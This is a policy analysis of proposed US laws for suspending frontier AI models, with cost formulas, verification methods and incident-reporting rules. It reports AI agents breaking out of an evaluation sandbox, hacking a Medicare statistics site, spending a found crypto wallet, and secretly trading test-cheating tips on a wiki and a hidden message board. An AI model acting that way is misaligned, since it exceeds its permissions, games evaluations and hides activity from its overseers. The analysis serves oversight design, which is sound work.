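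The Kill Switch Act covers misbehaviour by the model itself, such as interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, this definition includes a coding assistant that edits a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Officials would have to respond proportionately, which is the main protection against a shutdown over something so minor. The bill does not cover deliberate misuse by a person, so it would not have supported the June order.

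The bill might not cover the escape that drew attention to it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) appeared days after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI said happened "during an internal evaluation". The bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the model had left. But the company could plausibly respond that the evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill never defines.

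FRONTIER would treat such an escape differently. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the government could act only on large events. If a model left its sandbox, read one file on another company's server and stopped, Commerce would learn about it within 72 hours but could not suspend the model without finding a risk of mass harm. That limit seems about right for a single file. It would be less sensible after the fifth escape, and the bill provides no intermediate power to require better containment.

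The two bills also conflict. FRONTIER would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If Congress passed both as written, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was unenforceable. FRONTIER's clause would also prevent a repeat of the June letter on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, although officials could still give a different reason, such as foreign military use.

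A shutdown power has support in both parties. Lieu's co-sponsor is a Texas Republican. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

### A draft criterion

ARI wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model, with consequences that don't depend on "political whims". A usable criterion has to specify at least seven things in advance. The example below is for a hosted model that can hack, and its numbers are only illustrative.

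| What the criterion must specify | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Capability or event | Outsiders have a working way past the safeguards, and the model can then take over a defended test network |
| Evidence and confidence | Two independent teams each make 20 attempts with this model and 20 with the best freely downloadable one. For both teams, this model succeeds at least ten times and the downloadable one at most twice |
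| Less drastic steps | The developer may instead block the technique or limit hacking functions to verified users, if it can do so within 48 hours |
| Notice | 48 hours, with the evidence. If attacks are under way, the order can come first, with written reasons |
| Time limit | 14 days, renewable only on new written findings |
| Appeal | An independent panel decides within five days, and a court can hear the case at any time. The order stays in force meanwhile |
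| Restoring access | The repaired safeguards must stop at least 990 of 1,000 new attempts. If officials haven't tested the repair within three days, access returns automatically |

The criteria include a comparison with a downloadable model because suspending access achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If the two models were equally capable, results this far apart would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, even for one team.

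Suppose a criminal gang is using the model to break into hospitals. One team succeeds in 14 of its 20 attempts and the other in 16, while neither succeeds with the downloadable model. The case for suspension is clear, and the regulator can act immediately because attacks are under way. It can narrow the order once the developer has limited hacking functions to verified users. On day four the developer submits a repair that stops 996 of 1,000 attempts, and ordinary users regain full access.

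Suppose a researcher publishes a way past the safeguards and nobody has reported an attack. The teams succeed 11 and 8 times with the hosted model, and three times each with the downloadable one. The criterion isn't met, so the hosted model stays online. But the teams clearly do better with it, succeeding in 19 of 40 attempts, compared with six successes with the downloadable model.

Whether the rule produces the right result depends on the attacker. Someone who can make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time with the downloadable model (1 − 0.85¹⁰) and almost always with the hosted one, so suspending the hosted model would barely slow them down. Suspension would do more against an attacker who gets caught after one failure, because the chance of success on the first attempt would fall from 48% to 15%. The regulator should probably leave the hosted model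 running and give the developer a week to block the technique, but the draft lacks the second, lower threshold this would require.

Fable would probably not have met the criterion in June, since weaker models could find the same software flaws.

FRONTIER already includes several of these elements. Its orders would have to describe the dangerous circumstances, set a timetable and state what would end the restriction. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would also have to describe how. But the bill doesn't require officials to try a milder measure before a full suspension. The Kill Switch Act requires proportionate action and directs officials to consider a graduated system in which a developer could slow a model down, disable one capability or switch customers to an earlier version.

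### When a suspension is worth its cost

A regulator should suspend a model for as long as:

daily chance of harm that the suspension averts × size of the harm > daily cost of the suspension

If the suspension costs $20 million a day and the possible harm is $10 billion, the break-even probability is:

$20 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.002, or 0.2% a day

A daily risk of 0.2% amounts to about a 6% chance of at least one such disaster over a month and 52% over a year. A model with a 10% chance of causing the harm over a year would have a daily risk of only about 0.03%. Its expected harm would be $2.9 million a day, so it would keep running under the rule. Permanent safety requirements are a better response to a steady risk of that size, because a year's suspension would cost $7.3 billion to avert an expected $1 billion of harm.

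The probability in the formula includes only the risk that suspending the model would remove. If nine in ten attackers would switch to another model, suspension would avert only a tenth of the harm, so the total risk would have to reach 2% a day to justify it.

Passing the break-even test also doesn't make a full suspension the best choice. Suppose the daily chance of the $10 billion harm is 0.5%, which means $50 million a day in expected harm, and officials have three options:

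| Measure | Daily cost | Share of harm averted | Expected harm averted per day | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the known technique | $0.5 million | 50% | $25 million | $24.5 million |
| Limit hacking functions to verified users | $2 million | 80% | $40 million | $38 million |
| Suspend the whole model | $20 million | 95% | $47.5 million | $27.5 million |

The full suspension is worth more than its cost, but limiting hacking to verified users is better, because going from that limit to a full suspension costs an extra $18 million a day and averts only another $7.5 million in losses. The full suspension becomes the best option once the daily risk exceeds 1.2%.

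People will dispute every number in this calculation. The size of the harm depends partly on how officials value lives. At $10 million for each death prevented, an attack that killed 1,000 people would count as $10 billion in harm. There is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to estimate the probability, and careful experts could easily differ by a factor of 100. If officials put the daily chance of such an attack between 0.02% and 2%, the expected harm is between $2 million and $200 million a day.

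The loss to society from suspending access is also uncertain. A developer will probably quote its lost revenue, but the loss to society may be much smaller because many customers can use an older model for a few weeks. It could be larger if security teams lose a tool they were using to repair hospital networks, which would increase the harm from attackers who use other models.

Officials and developers also have opposite incentives. People will blame an official who leaves a dangerous model running, but few will notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary suspension. The developer pays for a suspension but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. A law can require both sides to publish their estimates and reasons, though this won't remove the uncertainty. It can also give the government the benefit of the doubt for the first two weeks and the developer afterwards, when officials have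 had time to gather evidence.

A company would similarly weigh the penalty for disobeying a suspension order against the cost of complying. If the suspension cost it $30 million a day in sales, the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million would be cheaper, at least until the Attorney General obtained a court order. FRONTIER's fines are lower, but anyone who wilfully violated an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which executives would take more seriously than a fine.

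### Drugs and aircraft

American drug regulation relies mainly on prior approval. A company has to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective, and the agency aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it. Patients wait longer if the agency is late. The health secretary can also suspend an approved drug that poses an imminent hazard, but has used that power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

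A ten-month review would be very slow for AI. Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting software flaws was only about seven months, so other models could have caught up before the review ended. Even a 30-day delay would cost $600 million at $20 million a day. To justify that cost, the review would have to reduce the chance of a $10 billion harm by an average of six percentage points per release. Officials could cut the cost by testing the model while the developer prepares to launch it.

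Aircraft also need certification before they carry passengers, but Boeing's 737 MAX shows why a regulator needs recall powers too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017. After one crashed in October 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second one crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries had done so.

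The FAA had made an estimate much like the one in the break-even formula, and it still acted too late. It handled the return to service better. In November 2020 it published the requirements for each aircraft to fly again, including new flight-control software, changes to the wiring and pilot training. Airlines knew exactly what to do, and outsiders could judge whether the repairs addressed the cause of the crashes.

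Hosted models should be easier to recall than aircraft, because a developer can switch a model off within hours and often move its users to an older one. But a model might help someone steal data or design a weapon without anybody noticing for months, whereas a plane crash is obvious and leaves wreckage that investigators can recover. A regulator that relies on recall therefore needs prompt incident reports and continued testing after release.

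### What officials can publish

Officials could publish their criteria for authorising and suspending access to AI models without telling attackers how to break into anything. They could state the capability that worries them, the number of attempts, the required success rate and the whole procedure for notice, appeals and restoring access. Driving examiners similarly publish the pass mark and the kinds of fault that fail a candidate, but not the route of each test.

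They should keep secret the test networks, unrepaired software flaws, working ways past the safeguards and the details of biological tasks. They could publish retired hacking tasks once the software's owners had repaired the flaws.

Whether to publish the pass mark is a harder choice. If developers know that ten successes in 20 triggers a suspension, one might train its model to score nine. Keeping the number secret would make this more difficult, but then developers couldn't plan their safeguards and outsiders couldn't check whether officials treated companies alike. It is better to publish the number and change the tasks often.

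The other difficulty is that a suspension might rest on intelligence, such as an intercepted message showing that a foreign group has found a way past the safeguards. FRONTIER would let officials redact published orders for national security if they explained what kind of material they had removed and why. But at a hearing they would have to show the developer everything they had relied on, with no exception for classified evidence. Officials might therefore leave their best evidence out of the case. A law could instead let lawyers with security clearances see classified evidence on the developer's behalf, although they might struggle to challenge technical evidence that they couldn't discuss with the company's engineers.

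### Carrying out a halt and checking it

An order to suspend access is useless if the developer can't carry it out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that "no law guarantees" that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. The Kill Switch Act would require them to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and suspend individual accounts.

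OpenAI says it can cut off the output of a model in development within 35 seconds of an order. If 1,000 copies of a model were each taking one action per second, they would take 35,000 more actions before they stopped. In the two and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed to stop a job in September, those copies could have taken nine million. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, so OpenAI's move to stopping such jobs automatically should help more than cutting the 35 seconds to ten.

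The figure also doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could halt a public service that runs in many data centres and through other companies' products. Anthropic took over four hours to shut down Fable and Mythos in June, though it may have spent part of that time deciding how to comply. Halting a model doesn't stop a program it has already installed on someone else's server. A sudden halt could also do damage if a hospital or power company depended on the model, which is a good reason to have a backup ready.

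Inspectors can easily check that a public service is off by trying to use it from several accounts and through different cloud companies. Internal deployment is harder to check, because a busy chip looks much the same from outside whichever model it is running. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify every halt through an audit, technical data from the system, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. It would also require the developer to preserve the weights and records, which investigators need. Anyone who still has the weights can start the model again, so inspectors would have to keep checking until the order ended. The developer could make this easier by encrypting the weights with two keys and giving one to the regulator, so that neither could restart the model alone, provided no other copy existed.

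Regulators could also test the shutdown switch before an emergency by ordering an unannounced halt of a less important model and timing each stage, from the phone call to the model's last reply. The drill should include checking that the caller is a real official, because a criminal who could imitate a regulator could shut down a service that millions of people rely on.

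## Keeping test results and rules valid as models change

A developer that repairs a model to get a suspension lifted may change it again the following week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Rules usually go out of date more slowly but take much longer to replace.

### How a finding expires

Suppose evaluators find in March that a model can't take over a defended network. In April the developer trains it further on programming, which also makes it better at hacking. In May the developer gives it a tool that scans networks, in June lets it spend ten hours on a task instead of one, and in July loosens a filter that annoyed customers. Any of these changes could have made the March finding false, even if the product kept the same name.

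Extra computing time can matter even if the model stays the same, because it allows more attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt measures something quite different from what a customer running 20 copies of the model can do.

The July breach of Hugging Face involved two of these changes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models, and agents that used very large amounts of reasoning did most of the damage. Tasks that looked impossible made the breach worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their secret message board. A shorter test with easier tasks and normal safeguards might not have revealed any problem.

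Fixes can also stop working. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the internal service that agents had been misusing. The team finished on 8 July, and agents regained internet access through the rebuilt service the same day.

### Conditions, triggers and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For a test of hacking ability, the list might look like this:

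| The finding assumes | It lapses when | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| These exact weights | The developer trains the model further | A short set of tests, then a full one if scores rise |
| These tools | The model gains a new one, such as a network scanner | Evaluators retest with the tool |
| Up to 100 million tokens per task | The developer raises the limit | Evaluators retest at the new limit |
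| These filters | The developer loosens or removes one | Testers attack the new version |
| A secure sandbox | A model gets out | An investigation, before anyone relies on the finding again |
| A date within the past six months | Six months pass | A full assessment |

Because some parts of a company change faster than others, Brundage and colleagues would examine governance and safety culture at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor fast-changing things such as a service's settings. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must review its framework at least once a year, and update it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk. "Materially" leaves a lot to the company's judgement, so a regulator would do better to specify in advance which changes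 require an update.

Automated checks can be simple. An outsider could send 1,000 harmful-looking requests to a public service every day and count the refusals. If the service refused 950 on Monday and 900 on Tuesday, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so the developer has probably changed something. The outsider should vary the requests, or the developer could learn to recognise them.

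Developers can also monitor what agents do. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so some harm may happen before it reacts. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

### Proving which model is running

None of this helps if the developer tests one model and sells another. An outsider can check for that in several ways, but none of them is complete.

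The simplest way to check whether a model has changed is a cryptographic fingerprint. A standard formula turns the file of weights into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The string reveals practically nothing about the weights, so the developer can safely give it to a regulator. But the fingerprint changes even when the model's behaviour hardly does, as can happen when a developer compresses a model to run more cheaply, so evaluators need a fingerprint for every version in use.

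A signed record adds the signer's name and, with a trusted timestamp, a date. For example, the developer might sign a statement that its service has used weights with a certain fingerprint, and the listed filters and tools, since 3 March. The signature also shows that nobody has altered the statement since it was signed. If the statement also goes into a public log that allows additions but no deletions, the developer can't quietly replace it later, although it could still have been false from the start.

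Hardware attestation lets an inspector check what software a machine has loaded. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer. The inspector sends the machine a random number, and the processor uses the key to sign it together with fingerprints of the loaded software. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old answer. If the software also checks the weights, the inspector learns that this machine loaded the tested model. Apple uses a related system for some of its AI services. A customer's device sends data to a server only after verifying that the server runs publicly listed software.

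Attestation is weakest against whoever owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected server processors and forge attestations. The attack requires physical access, which a developer or its cloud provider has.

Outsiders can also check whether a model has changed by comparing its outputs with those of a reference version. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with outputs from the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 services differed measurably. Some of those differences may have come from harmless compression. For a closed model, the evaluator would need reference answers from the tested version.

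| Method | What it proves | What it leaves unproved | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Two files are identical | That the service uses either file | Routine for software |
| Signed, logged record | Who made a statement, and that it hasn't changed | That the statement is true | Routine for software and websites |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded particular software | What other machines run; safety from physical attack | On sale for single servers; unproven across a frontier developer's data centres |
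| Comparing outputs | The service behaves like the tested model on the sampled requests | That the weights are identical, or that other requests get the same model | Works in research; easiest with public weights |

Regulators could start with the first two methods now. An inspector could choose a few live servers without warning, compute the fingerprints and compare them with the signed record. The record should cover filters, tools and computing limits as well as weights, because the right model with the wrong settings can be as dangerous as the wrong model. These checks wouldn't reveal a stronger model that staff use on machines the inspector doesn't know about.

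### What OpenAI's tests missed

Sheahan (2026) of OpenAI acknowledged in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only after people start using a model. Incident reports are therefore a check on the tests, and OpenAI published an unusual number of them in 2026.

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases in which its models had done things the company would not have wanted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI grader marked some of its responses correct. In another, on 26 June, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, after reasoning that the funds were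 "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation activity. It deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing cases, particularly as it isn't the only company with such problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

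But OpenAI did not volunteer that for about two months its agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, making more than 15,000 edits. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, independent researchers traced the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but that doesn't quite address the claim about executives.

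### The Medicare breach

The best-documented delay concerns an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the site and took public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

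| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

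The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). That criticism is fair, but government staff also took nine days to pass on the news.

Reporting deadlines would have fixed only part of this. They normally run from when a company discovers an incident, so they would not have affected the first 54 days, when only better monitoring could have helped. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day one on 27 August, both well before OpenAI sent its email. Under the Californian and European rules, reports go to the developer's regulators, not to a victim in Canberra. A law should also require the developer to tell the victim directly, through a contact that somebody monitors day and night.

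Existing rules may not cover such cases. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU Code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers must also explain the root cause and update the authorities at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The Medicare breach might count as a cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident fits none of the categories cleanly, although the European Commission did receive a report about it. California's SB 53 covers models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls, but not when they do so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Tyler Johnston, who runs a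 watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that no US transparency law covers events like these.

OpenAI responded voluntarily in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which lets any employee flag a case. The company will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases that involve third parties go on a slower track. That gives OpenAI time to warn a victim before attackers learn of the weakness, but it also gives the loosest deadline to the cases outsiders most need to hear about. A regulator could receive early, confidential notice of every case, and the public could be told later.

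### Staff who speak up

Employees sometimes know about a problem before any auditor does. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant what the team had seen was, so nobody connected it to the outage until agents had attacked another company.

Better internal channels might have helped. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report anonymously and forbids retaliation. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and violations of the law, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It also protects any California-based employee who tells the authorities that a company has broken its own safety framework, because doing so is a violation of the law. In the EU, staff whose contracts fall under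 European law have had enforceable protection since August 2026.

These protections have a gap. An OpenAI employee who knew about the wiki might have had no catastrophic danger or broken rule to report. SB 53 also protects reports to officials and certain colleagues, but the employees in that case spoke to journalists. A simple improvement would be to protect anyone who tells a regulator about an incident that the company should have reported, or about a test result that no longer holds. ARI would let such a disclosure trigger an immediate examination. However, whistleblowers can't report what nobody has noticed. Of the four June incidents that OpenAI published in October, the company didn't learn of three until August or September.

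### Updating the standards on a schedule

Legislators can put either a fixed number or a procedure for setting one in a statute. A fixed number is easy to read and hard for officials to weaken quietly, but changing it usually takes another law. A procedure allows the number to be updated as models change, as long as someone is required to use it.

ARI's proposal is the most developed version of the second approach. Congress would fix the list of dangers, which a regulator could add to but not shorten. The regulator would set minimum standards for each danger and revise them on a fixed cycle, using research, test results and best practices that developers have already shown to be feasible. The compute threshold would also be reviewed regularly and eventually replaced by a definition based on capability. The standards' methods could change, but the safety margin could never fall below that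 of the previous cycle.

That last rule prevents the kind of retreat seen in developers' voluntary promises, but it also makes mistakes harder to undo. If the regulator set too wide a margin for a danger that turned out to be minor, it would have to keep that margin until Congress intervened. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but that is a long time to leave a mistake in place. It would be better to let the regulator narrow a margin after publishing its evidence and getting an independent panel to agree.

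### What an 18-month delay costs

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If measured capability doubles every four months, an 18-month delay allows 4.5 doublings, or about a 23-fold rise. Current measurements are rough, but they suggest that a four-month doubling time isn't an extreme assumption. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, was 2.7 hours for an OpenAI model in November 2025 and 11.3 hours for another in June 2026, which implies a doubling about every 3.4 months. From 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

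| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 6-fold |
| 4 months (illustration) | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 3.4 months (two OpenAI models) | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold | 40-fold |

The last row is very uncertain because it is based on two models and two different sets of tasks, and METR didn't consider the June figure robust. Given METR's 5-to-40-hour interval for that figure, growth over 18 months could range from 5-fold to 1,000-fold. A 23-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean a 23-fold increase in danger. But even the slowest estimate would turn an 11-hour task into one of more than 50 hours, so a standard written for the models of January 2027 could be badly outdated by July 2028.

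This is the difficulty with SAFE's 18-month wait for most of its measures. The government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and rushing the standards might be worse than delaying them. California's reporting rules would continue in the meantime. But SAFE's early emergency powers are a poor substitute for routine tests, because officials can't use them until they know about a danger.

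Congress could shorten the gap by starting each duty as soon as it is ready, so that only the duties that need trained government evaluators have to wait. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and signed records of model versions could begin within 60 or 90 days because they don't depend on new test standards. Four large developers already follow the EU Code, which could serve as a temporary standard until the American one is finished.

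Regular disclosures on automated AI research could also start early. ARI would require them every quarter, because AI that speeds up its own development could make standards outdated before their next scheduled revision. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, so this concern is more than theoretical. Companies would report figures that examiners can check, and would describe how well people still supervise the work. They would have four business days to report a material change, the same deadline that US securities rules set for public companies to report many major events.

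Three months is a sensible interval because, at a four-month doubling time, capability would grow about 1.7-fold between reports, compared with eightfold between annual ones. The weak point is the choice of figures, since staff impressions can be far off, as Anthropic's Slack polls were. A regulator should therefore ask for measures such as the share of research tasks that agents finish without help, defined the same way for every company. ARI would keep the filings confidential and publish a combined report once a year, so the public would see the figures late. A short quarterly summary would help, though with only five or so companies it might reveal whose research was accelerating.

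### Whether constant revision makes rules unpredictable

A company may spend a year and billions of dollars on a model. If the tests change every few months, the company can't know at the start which ones the model will have to pass, and small developers will struggle even to follow the revisions. Frequent updates also give lobbyists more chances to weaken the rules and officials more chances to favour one company.

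Fixed numbers don't avoid this problem, because officials tend to improvise when the law no longer fits the technology, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026. Scheduled revisions would be much easier for companies to plan for.

Flu vaccines show that a standard can change predictably. The World Health Organization recommends new strains twice a year, on a known timetable, and manufacturers replace the strains without proving the whole vaccine again. Manufacturers therefore know what an update will involve and when it will come before they know which strains they will need.

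AI regulators could similarly publish new tests every six months, give developers 90 days before those tests become binding, and let a model that has already started its final assessment finish under the old ones. Capability could grow 1.7-fold during the notice period, so regulators would need a narrow exception for urgent dangers. They should have to give written reasons each time they use it, and any test introduced this way should lapse at the next scheduled revision unless they adopt it through the normal process.

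ARI's plan is less predictable when the regulator and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, because further development or deployment would stop until they settled the matter. The plan sets no deadline, so a disagreement over one filter could delay a product for months. A time limit and an independent decision would remove most of that uncertainty, and the regulator could still revise the standard as often as needed to keep up with the models.
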